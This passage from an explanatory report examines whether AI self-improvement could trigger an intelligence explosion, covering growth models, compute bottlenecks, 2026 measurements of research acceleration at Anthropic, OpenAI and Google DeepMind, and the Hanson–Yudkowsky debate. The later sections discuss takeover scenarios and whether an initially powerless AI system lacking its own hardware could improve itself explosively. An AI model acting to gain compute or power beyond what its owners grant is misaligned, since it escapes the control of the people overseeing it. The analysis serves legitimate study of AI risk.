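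A fixed delay also rules out the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If every trip takes at least, say, a day, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capabilities can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten it that far.

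Yet growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and Ord argues that this is the normal result when a loop has a fixed delay and strong returns. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a version of this for the growth equation used here. With any fixed delay, software quality stays finite at every date, whatever r is. But if r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in each delay period. With r at 1.4, a system 100 times better than the first would be followed by systems roughly 600, 8,000 and 300,000 times better than the first.

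Delays therefore postpone an explosion more than they prevent one. Developers could also shorten the delays. In Eth and Davidson's example, a laboratory divides a 30-fold gain in training efficiency between runs that take a third of the time and models that use ten times as much effective compute. Researchers can also keep improving an existing model through post-training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go, and a shorter run helps little if the experiments before it still take months.

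### Limits on parallel work

The growth equation also becomes implausible when the workforce is very large. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast, so a doubling that takes 4.5 months today would take about three hours. Many useful experiments take longer than that. Some discoveries have to come in order, because researchers can't improve on a method before somebody has found it.

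Ho and Whitfill accept this criticism of the equation they used. Economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few percent a year, without any sudden increase in researchers. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, who developed the idea further in a July 2026 paper on the limits of parallel research. In this alternative, the state of the technology limits how much research effort is useful at any time. Extra researchers soon add almost nothing, but the limit rises as the field advances.

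AI systems could partly avoid this limit by thinking faster instead of adding more copies. A system that can do a month's thinking in a day gets through reasoning and coding faster, even when the steps have to happen in order. A long experiment on a fixed set of chips still takes as long as before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that limits on parallel work and on coordination may slow research before training delays do.

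### Tasks that AI systems cannot do

The discussion so far has assumed that AI systems do all the research. If people still have to do some of it, their part can slow the whole process, however fast the rest becomes. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on feedback loops in software and hardware research. It found that automation can in principle trigger an explosion even while people still do some tasks, provided that it spreads quickly enough in both kinds of research.

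*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, models AI progress as having two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much work they do per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. Both parts therefore need returns above 1 for self-improvement to speed up, and the lower return determines what happens in the long run.

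Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency by dividing its annual growth rate, 0.92 in logarithms (about 2.5-fold a year), by growth of 0.86 in research staff, which gives 1.07. He measures capability by the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do, and gets a return of 3.45.

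The capability figure depends on 96 test tasks having the same spread of lengths as the work in an AI laboratory, and on length being the only thing that makes a task hard. But choosing a research direction may take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be beyond a system that can complete week-long programming tasks.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The share of simulations with an explosion rose from zero among the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% among the 20% with the fastest.

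This model leaves out experiment compute. Including fixed experiment compute with an exponent of two-thirds would cut both returns to a third of their values, about 1.15 for capability and 0.36 for efficiency. On the other side, the model counts superhuman judgement about research only as an efficiency gain, and it never allows full automation. Tadepalli says that case would need a different model.

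### Data and easy improvements

A shortage of data could slow self-improvement more unevenly, because many practical skills lack the quick automatic checks that exist for code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones lag because good training data is scarce. But they suggest that a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with the broad capabilities too.

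Developers can probably benefit only once from cleaning up the text that models first learn from. Cunningham and colleagues think post-training data is easier to expand, because AI systems could help design the exercises that later systems practise on.

Another sceptical argument is that AI systems will soon use up the improvements they can find. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples, with each system able to reach only a certain height. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found gains cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors could still improve the program at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

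The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence. The stronger reply is that the argument that easy improvements run out applies to one generation of AI systems. If that generation's gains are enough to build a more capable successor, the successor can find improvements that were too hard for its predecessor. Self-improvement stalls only if a generation runs out of improvements it can find before it can build a better successor.

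Improvements might run out sooner if the hardware stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers used to find easy improvements each time larger computers became available, and that fixed hardware would end this supply. Cunningham and colleagues answer that AI systems that expected no more compute might look for methods suited to small runs, and so keep making progress after the usual kind had stopped.

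### Adding the loops together

A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself may still help progress accelerate if the hardware can grow. Better AI systems earn more money, which buys more chips and data for building even better systems. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up. For example, if the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the two economic loops have strengths of 0.25 and 0.2, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates.

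Research on hardware has also had higher returns than research on software. Eth and Davidson report that, for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the cost of computation halved about five times whenever cumulative research spending doubled, though this may be an overestimate. But the hardware loops are slower than the software loop.

For the software loop alone, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI systems must help with research for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They put the returns to research at 1, so research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to maintain the pace of progress. Each point must then raise research effort by about 15%.

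They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it had little clear effect on productivity, so the fourfold gain works out to 9% a point, compounded. That estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because engineers' labour is only part of research effort. On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

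That conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration very loose in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They got returns of 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, as Ho now guesses, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% a point, which is below their estimate of the current gain. The gain per point has probably been rising too, so an average since early 2025 may understate how much the newest systems contribute.

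## What has happened as AI systems have taken over research work?

In 2026, research labour grew much faster than compute at some leading companies, so their records offer a partial test of the models above. Much of the extra labour came from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In October, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 working days' worth of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If an agent's working day were worth a person's, total research labour would have grown more than fourfold in those five months. OpenAI's spending on compute roughly triples each year, which amounts to about 1.6-fold growth over five months.

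An agent's day is usually worth much less than a person's, though, and the supply of chips was growing too. The extra labour also uses compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, puts the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, well above the salary of a junior research scientist there, which is about $350,000. The agent figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower, but it is clearly turning a lot of compute into research labour.

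### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. Their list of what they could see, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains, training compute figures, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

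METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

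METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs kept getting larger, but at the same rate as before, which can only explain progress at the old rate. METR attributes most of the acceleration, about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it considers that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On these numbers, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

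This counts against a tight compute bottleneck, partly because informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. METR reasoned that a marked acceleration would be surprising because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The evidence has a large gap, however. METR's published statement rules out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute, which makes up most research compute. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before, chips may account for some of the gain that METR credits to AI labour. METR saw data that bear on this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces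 a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but outsiders are left to rely on the judgement of METR's staff, who disagreed among themselves.

METR lists several other possible errors. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, where AI systems improve most easily, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, so an average over the whole year may be too low. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models.

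METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration, and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as more data came in, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it applies to a company that keeps buying chips very quickly. Anthropic could have enough compute for a year of planned growth and still run short soon after chip deliveries stopped.

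### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies that have published measurements show smaller changes.

| Company | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | its own trend before October 2025 | its own trend since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | 14 index points a year (Epoch AI, public models since September 2024) | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | 1.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.091 points a month before April 2026 | 0.118 points a month since | 1.3 |

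OpenAI's recent pace comes from an internal version of Epoch AI's index, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November findings. The earlier pace in that row is Epoch AI's estimate for the leading models of all companies, so the comparison is rough. It is also of little use for judging the surge in agents' work, because most of that surge came after May 2026, while the recent pace is an average that starts nine months earlier.

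OpenAI's researchers did run more experiments. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025. Over the same period, more researchers started using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's supply of chips also grew a lot. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

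When new security restrictions freed up chips at OpenAI that summer, researchers quickly found other uses for most of them. On August 7, the company restricted work on its new Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers had other experiments waiting, as one would expect where compute is scarce, though any company that pays for chips around the clock has a reason to keep them in use.

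Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant overall speed-up in AI research. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the evidence, which included a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and an index built from 92 tests. The index has risen about 30% faster since April, but the difference is not statistically significant. With so few months of data, the result is compatible with either no acceleration or a fairly large one. Google DeepMind's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

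Google DeepMind also seems to have handed less of the work to AI. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people still had to revise about 88% of the changes. The share of changes that researchers delegated entirely to an agent rose only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Because the company had not yet added much AI labour, its small acceleration is weak evidence that such labour doesn't help.

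Google DeepMind's leaders have since sounded more enthusiastic. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with driving the recent leap in the company's models. He spoke in late November, after several newer releases, so the acceleration may have started after the period the October report covered. But he was also promoting those models, and a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

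Vihan Jain, who leads the company's work on self-improvement, described a post-training team that starts asking for a larger quota of Argon instead of raw chips. If teams make that choice, they value another hour of AI labour more than another hour of experiments, at least at the current mix of the two.

### What the productivity figures imply

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than any of these indexes show. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this is double the average from a few months earlier, when they were using a previous model.

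With a few assumptions, we can use this figure to estimate how much labour matters. Suppose that staff really are 12 times as productive, that the pace of progress has doubled as a result, and that progress responds to labour as in the Cobb-Douglas formula. The exponent a on labour then satisfies 12^a = 2, so

a = ln 2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.28

This calculation treats all progress as something that extra research labour can speed up. But part of it comes from larger training runs, and METR thinks their growth did not speed up. Suppose growth in compute supplied half of the earlier progress and continued as before. If total progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, compute still supplied half a unit, while software's contribution tripled from half a unit to one and a half. The exponent is then ln 3 / ln 12, or about 0.44. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of one-third, derived from spending shares, lies between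 this figure and the previous one.

The agreement means little, because the answer depends so heavily on the productivity figure. The table repeats the calculation for smaller gains.

| True gain in productivity | Exponent if all progress doubled | Exponent if software progress tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 6 times | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2.8 times | 0.67 | 1.06 |

There are good reasons to use one of the lower rows. The staff who reported a twelvefold gain were using a model Anthropic had just trained, but researchers did most of the year's work with weaker models. An engineer who finishes a coding task 12 times as fast may also spend most of the week on other work. Shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times.

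People are also bad at judging such gains. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools of early 2025 were far worse than today's, so the trial is weak evidence about the size of current gains, but it shows that users can get even the direction wrong. In May, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

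If staff overrate their productivity, the true exponent is higher than the one in the first row, and labour matters more. The same is true if ideas became harder to find during the year, since some of the extra labour then went into maintaining the old pace. If chips or other causes produced part of the acceleration, the true exponent is lower. For example, if AI raised the pace only 1.7-fold and staff really were 12 times as productive, the first exponent would drop to about 0.22.

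In a survey with better questions, OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone who gave both answers would consider the two losses equally bad. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, with exponents that add up to 1, this means 0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a), so a, the exponent on labour, is about 0.41.

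The same answers imply a modest benefit from the agents. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would be as productive as the full team without agents, each person is doing 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much work. With an exponent of 0.41, that speeds up research by about 23%, which is close to the small acceleration in OpenAI's index and far from a twelvefold gain in productivity. However, nobody had to make the trade, and a team could probably manage without some colleagues more easily for three months than for three years. Researchers were more enthusiastic in answering another question, with 27 of 28 preferring the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae.

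### An estimate from the amount of code

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from what people produced. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked how much faster everyone would have to work at everything they do to be equally useful. He calls this speedup researcher uplift.

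If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI does not help with the other half, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, in the Cobb-Douglas case. Kwa found that this figure barely changes over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results.

He attributes this to how researchers divide their time. If code is a poor replacement for other work, they will spend less time coding as it gets faster. To still produce eight times as much code, they must have become extremely fast at it, and the time they saved went into other research. If code is a good replacement, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller gain in speed would explain the eightfold increase. These effects roughly cancel out. The eightfold increase also rules out the extreme case in which every piece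 of code needs a fixed amount of other work, because code output could then have doubled at most.

The uplift estimate of 2.8 is weakest in assuming that today's code is as useful as the old code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per finished task, although that figure is very imprecise. Adjusting for it lowers the uplift to about 2.1. People also write programs they would not have bothered with before, some of which contribute little to research. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might have very little value. Useful code would then have increased roughly 2.5-fold, and the uplift would be about 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate is around 2.5.

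Faster researchers still have to wait for chips, so research speeds up by less than the researchers do. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so a 2.5-fold uplift in labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast. This fits reasonably well with METR's later finding that the pace of progress had about doubled by October, when the agents were better. But the exponent is itself a judgement about how much compute matters, so the fit isn't independent evidence for it.

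### What this says about substitution

The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against the lowest estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ. If software progress tripled, research input must have at least tripled too, unless adding researchers speeds up progress more than proportionally. With equal weights on compute and labour and a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research input, which is too little to explain a tripling, however productive Anthropic's staff are.

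The argument depends on several uncertain figures. At the bottom of METR's confidence interval, total progress is 1.5 times as fast and software progress is twice as fast, which is right at the ceiling. Faster growth in experiment compute would raise the ceiling.

Higher values of σ are much harder to tell apart. With equal weights, 12 times the labour raises research input 3-fold if σ is 0.83 and 3.5-fold if it is 1. No measurement described here is precise enough to detect that difference, even though only the lower value implies a ceiling. Companies may have to add far more AI labour before anyone can tell from their records whether a shortage of chips will eventually stop the gains.

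### Engineering or ideas

Those calculations treat research labour as a single quantity, but agents are much better at some parts of the work than at others. From March to October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, 35% of attempts to launch one, and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

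The low figure for code is surprising, because tests can catch many coding mistakes quickly. One possible explanation is that researchers give agents routine runs to watch but hard programming jobs in large, complicated systems. OpenAI says that changes in what people delegate may also explain some of the improvement over time.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this kind of company data to challenge forecasts based on benchmarks. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that agents in real laboratories can handle only much shorter tasks than the forecasts assume. This weakens estimates, such as Tadepalli's, that infer the automation of research from the length of test tasks. But improvement inside OpenAI was not slow, since its agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Naam's evidence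 of slower growth comes from a stricter standard, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time.

OpenAI's most useful evidence on innovative talent comes from asking researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the people who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the AI agent Codex. One said that Codex had identified key insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

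The researchers' accounts fit the other evidence, although credit of this kind is hard to assign and researchers may prefer to keep it for themselves. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. At Google DeepMind, people remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

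So far, AI has mostly given companies more engineering labour, while the same people still decide what to try. If research speeds up under these conditions, engineering was a constraint, but that doesn't tell us what would happen if good judgement became abundant too. Better judgement could help more than extra engineering does, because better choices reduce the number of experiments needed, whereas faster engineers mainly use up the compute for experiments sooner.

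The division may not last. One pretraining researcher at OpenAI claimed to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not confident that this would stay true for long. None of the central pretraining ideas in one model came from AI, but AI had helped develop several of those in a model two months later. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they make a permanent human advantage in ideas look doubtful.

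### What mathematics can show

AI has gone further in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns*, cites the proof as a sign that AI is becoming superhuman at proving theorems and finding counterexamples in the most formal parts of mathematics. But he is skeptical of an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues' central figures suggest.

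Even here, people disagree about where the idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But getting from the method to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades takes many further ideas, and these can hardly all be called engineering.

Mathematics comes close to testing what abundant thinking can do without experiments. A mathematician needs no training runs, and a computer can check a fully formal proof with little compute. AI systems still need compute for inference, sometimes a great deal of it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years for one person working full time. OpenAI could fit this into four days because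 the agents spent every hour reasoning and didn't have to wait for experiments.

Good judgement also matters less when checking an idea takes little compute. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 ideas, of which one is right. In mathematics, it can run them all through a checker that rejects the failures. If the ideas are new ways to train a model, each needs a training run, and the results of a small run may not hold for a large model, so the same system would make much slower progress with equally good ideas. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI systems can come up with difficult ideas, but not that they can tell which ones deserve a test that uses a lot of compute.

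Mathematicians had also long agreed that the Navier–Stokes problem was worth solving and on what would count as a solution. But an AI researcher has to decide which weakness of a model to work on, and often has to invent a way to measure improvement.

Some AI research resembles mathematics. For example, a system can prove that a faster algorithm gives the same result as a slower one. Progress in mathematics is a better guide to what AI systems could achieve in such research than to how quickly they would find a successor to the transformer.

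## How far could an AI system with no hardware of its own improve itself?

How far an AI system could improve itself without more hardware depends on how much of AI research can be done by thinking alone. If all of it were like proving theorems, the system could get a long way on whatever computer it already ran on. In the 2000s, people who worried about AI often imagined a program doing this by rewriting its own code, becoming a better programmer, and using its new skill to rewrite the code again.

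### A program that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, made the best-known argument that an AI system could rapidly improve itself in blog posts debating the economist Robin Hanson. One of them, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), compares self-improvement to compound interest. Someone who spends the interest on a bond receives the same amount each year, but someone who uses it to buy more bonds gets exponential growth. An AI system that improves its own thinking is like the investor who buys more bonds, because it also gets better at making improvements. Yudkowsky expected such a system either to run out of improvements quickly or to "FOOM", meaning improve at an explosive rate. Progress slow enough for people to follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

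The growth models described earlier allow for more outcomes between these, because self-improvement that eventually fades can still make software much better in its first year.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and, near the end, lists Yudkowsky's positions. He expects an AI system that can improve itself strongly to reach abilities near the limits of its current hardware. He also expects a well-designed mind to need less data and fewer computing steps than a person. He usually meant weeks or hours by "fast", according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, though he said two years would be fast enough for his argument.

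Yet *Hard Takeoff* also includes an example in which fixed hardware nearly halts self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system on a thousand processors that is still improving itself, but so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. He says that for practical purposes it has stopped. More compute could restart it, much as extra uranium can start a chain reaction in a pile that was too small. He guesses that 10,000 times the compute might make such a system improve ten times as fast, which implies an exponent on compute of 1/4.

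### Hanson's objections

Early in the debate, before Yudkowsky wrote *Hard Takeoff*, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help it make better tools, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

The closest real case of self-improvement that Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to keep improving its own tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, years ahead of almost everyone else. But the tools didn't make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well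 as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because better software did not give Engelbart's programmers better brains. *Why AI may not foom*, an early forum post, makes the same point with a calculation. If programmers spend 5% of their time looking through code, a tool that makes this instant speeds up their work by only about 5%. An AI system could in principle improve every step. But according to the post, a mind built from many different parts would have a problem like Engelbart's, since improving one part would do little for the whole.

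Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky's scenario needed far too much growth. He estimated that a system would have to become more than 10^20 times as capable, over sixty doublings, to go within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. In most of history, dozens of factors have developed together, producing ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Yudkowsky said he had something less extreme in mind. He expected years of work to bring the system to a critical point, followed by a gain of 100-fold to a million-fold before it could build molecular-scale machines.

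Yudkowsky argued that progress would not stall at human level because human thought has obvious flaws. He said scientists chase false leads and cling to silly ideas, and he guessed that correcting such faults would make their thinking at least a thousand times as productive. Hanson replied that people can spot a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

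Yudkowsky applied the thousandfold figure only to "the cognitive part of the process", which matters a lot if research also needs experiments. When labour has an exponent of one-third, a thousand times the thinking makes research only ten times as fast. A lone system would also find it harder to collect Hanson's small insights if each one needed a test, although Hanson based his objection on the number of insights, not the cost of computers.

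After another debate in 2011, Hanson still thought it "quite unlikely" that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks (*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later description of the scenario, in which the AI system and a small supporting team begin with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". This is close to an AI system that starts without power, except that it has people helping it.

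AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected, with many companies adding improvements to methods they largely share. But Yudkowsky's main prediction was about what happens once AI systems understand AI well enough to do the research themselves. AI systems have only recently begun to contribute research ideas, so progress before 2026 is little evidence for or against his prediction.

### Late software and cheap hardware

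A self-improving program would also go further if cheap hardware were plentiful when it arrived. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, said most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, computers might already be able to run AI systems far faster than human speed by the time anyone worked out how to write them. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) calls this surplus a "computing overhang".

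Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined what such a surplus would mean. They started from a common forecast that computers as powerful as a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, human-level AI would follow within a few more, and an intelligence explosion would come soon after. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, explains why they doubted that the software would automatically follow the hardware. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. Progress in AI may have depended on rare insights that a larger workforce could not produce any sooner. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working for ten.

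They then compared two cases. If the software comes early, developers will build the first human-level system on about the largest computer they can afford and have little money left for extra copies, so an intelligence explosion can at first go no faster than hardware grows. If the software comes late, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years, and the missing insight arrives 20 years after a project could first have afforded to run one human-level system. The same budget would then pay for about 1,000 copies on the first day.

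AI progress would therefore jump suddenly if the software came late and rise more smoothly if it came early. Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to see how AI could arrive late and still develop smoothly. Sandberg thought a late arrival would be more dangerous. AI would have disappointed people for so long that most societies would be unprepared, and whoever developed it first would be tempted to compromise on safety.

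Today's AI industry partly resembles each case. Developers train their best models near the limit of what they can afford, as in the early case. But training a model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it, so a company with enough chips to train a frontier model can use them to run an enormous number of copies. There is therefore already an overhang for thinking, but not for experiments, since the companies' researchers find uses for nearly all the chips they can get.

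### The argument in premises

These ideas and the modern evidence on compute fit together into an argument that a system without hardware would struggle to improve itself explosively:

1. Compute is the bottleneck in AI research, because progress depends on experiments and training runs that use a lot of it.
2. Thinking, even a great deal of very good thinking, can make up for only a small part of the missing compute.
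3. Better software does not remove the shortage, because useful experiments and better successors keep needing a large amount of compute.
4. An initially powerless AI system can use only the compute that its owners give it, which is a small fraction of what a leading company uses.
5. The supply of chips grows slowly, and the people who own them can refuse to share.
6. So explosive self-improvement without control of infrastructure is harder than it would be if ideas were the bottleneck.

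The conclusion is only comparative, so it doesn't rule out a system that improves itself quickly on a small budget, as long as a larger budget would have made this easier.

The claims about ownership and supply are the least controversial, although a system that already does research on a company's chips may have a far larger share of them than is assumed in premise 4. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Even if compute is the bottleneck today, in the sense that a laboratory would gain more from doubling its chips than from doubling its staff, a system a thousand times better at thinking might find a way around the shortage. Premise 3 also depends partly on whether better thinking can overcome the shortage, since software removes it only if someone discovers how to learn enough from ever smaller experiments.

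IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reproduces Sandberg's list of seven possible limits on self-improvement, which includes investment, software complexity and the time signals take to travel, as well as experiments and hardware. IEET thinks that none of these makes an intelligence explosion unworkable. But a system that owns nothing would face several of these limits together, because experiments need hardware and hardware needs investment.

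### A resource budget

A rough calculation shows how much depends on premise 2. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests of AI research skills, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, assuming that expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's models.

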